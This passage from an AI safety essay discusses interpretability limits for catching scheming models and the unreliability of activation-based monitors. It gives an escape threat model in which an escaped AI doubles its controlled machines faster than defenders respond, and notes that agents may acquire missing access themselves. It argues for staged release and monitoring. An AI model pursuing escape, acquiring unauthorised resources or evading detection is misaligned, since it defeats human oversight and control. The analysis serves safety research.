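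The descriptions may still be wrong. Training rewards the two copies for accurate reconstruction, but not directly for making the descriptions true or easy to understand. Success with a model that researchers misaligned on purpose is also limited evidence about a schemer that arose by accident and is trying to avoid detection. In Greenblatt's terms, interpretability could raise X, but nobody knows by how much.

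*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, towards safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. Part of the reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on this, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move in 2025, as Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Because two of the leading teams now have other goals, the full understanding of GPT-2 Small that one of Barak's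 critics wanted may take a long time.

### Detecting that the world has become vulnerable

Even a perfect test of a model's abilities wouldn't show whether the world could withstand them. Suppose an escaped AI doubles the number of machines it controls every three days. If defenders take nine days to shut it down, it will have eight times as many machines as it started with, and if they take 30 days, about 1,000 times as many. Evaluators could estimate the doubling time by testing the model, but to estimate the response time they would have to test the defenders, for example with an unannounced drill involving cloud companies and governments.

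The world's vulnerability can also change while a model stays the same. In late 2026, after recent advances in code-breaking, US government agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*). If somebody published a quick way to break a widely used form of encryption, an AI released a year earlier might be able to enter systems that had been closed to it, and its earlier test scores would be out of date.

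An inability argument that depends on a model's surroundings can fail for a similar reason. For example, a developer may say that a model can't move money because it has no bank account. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* notes that such arguments get weaker as AIs become more autonomous, because a capable enough agent could get the missing access itself. Some abilities may also appear only when millions of people and other AIs interact with a model, and testers can't fully reproduce those conditions beforehand.

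The Institute for Security and Technology therefore argues that tests before release are still necessary but shouldn't be the main basis for control. It would put more weight on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and repeatedly renewing permission to operate. This would help people notice a growing dependence on AI or a weakness in their defences that no test of the model could reveal. But a staged release is only safe while people could recover from a failure at the next stage, so developers would still need to judge whether recovery is possible before each expansion.
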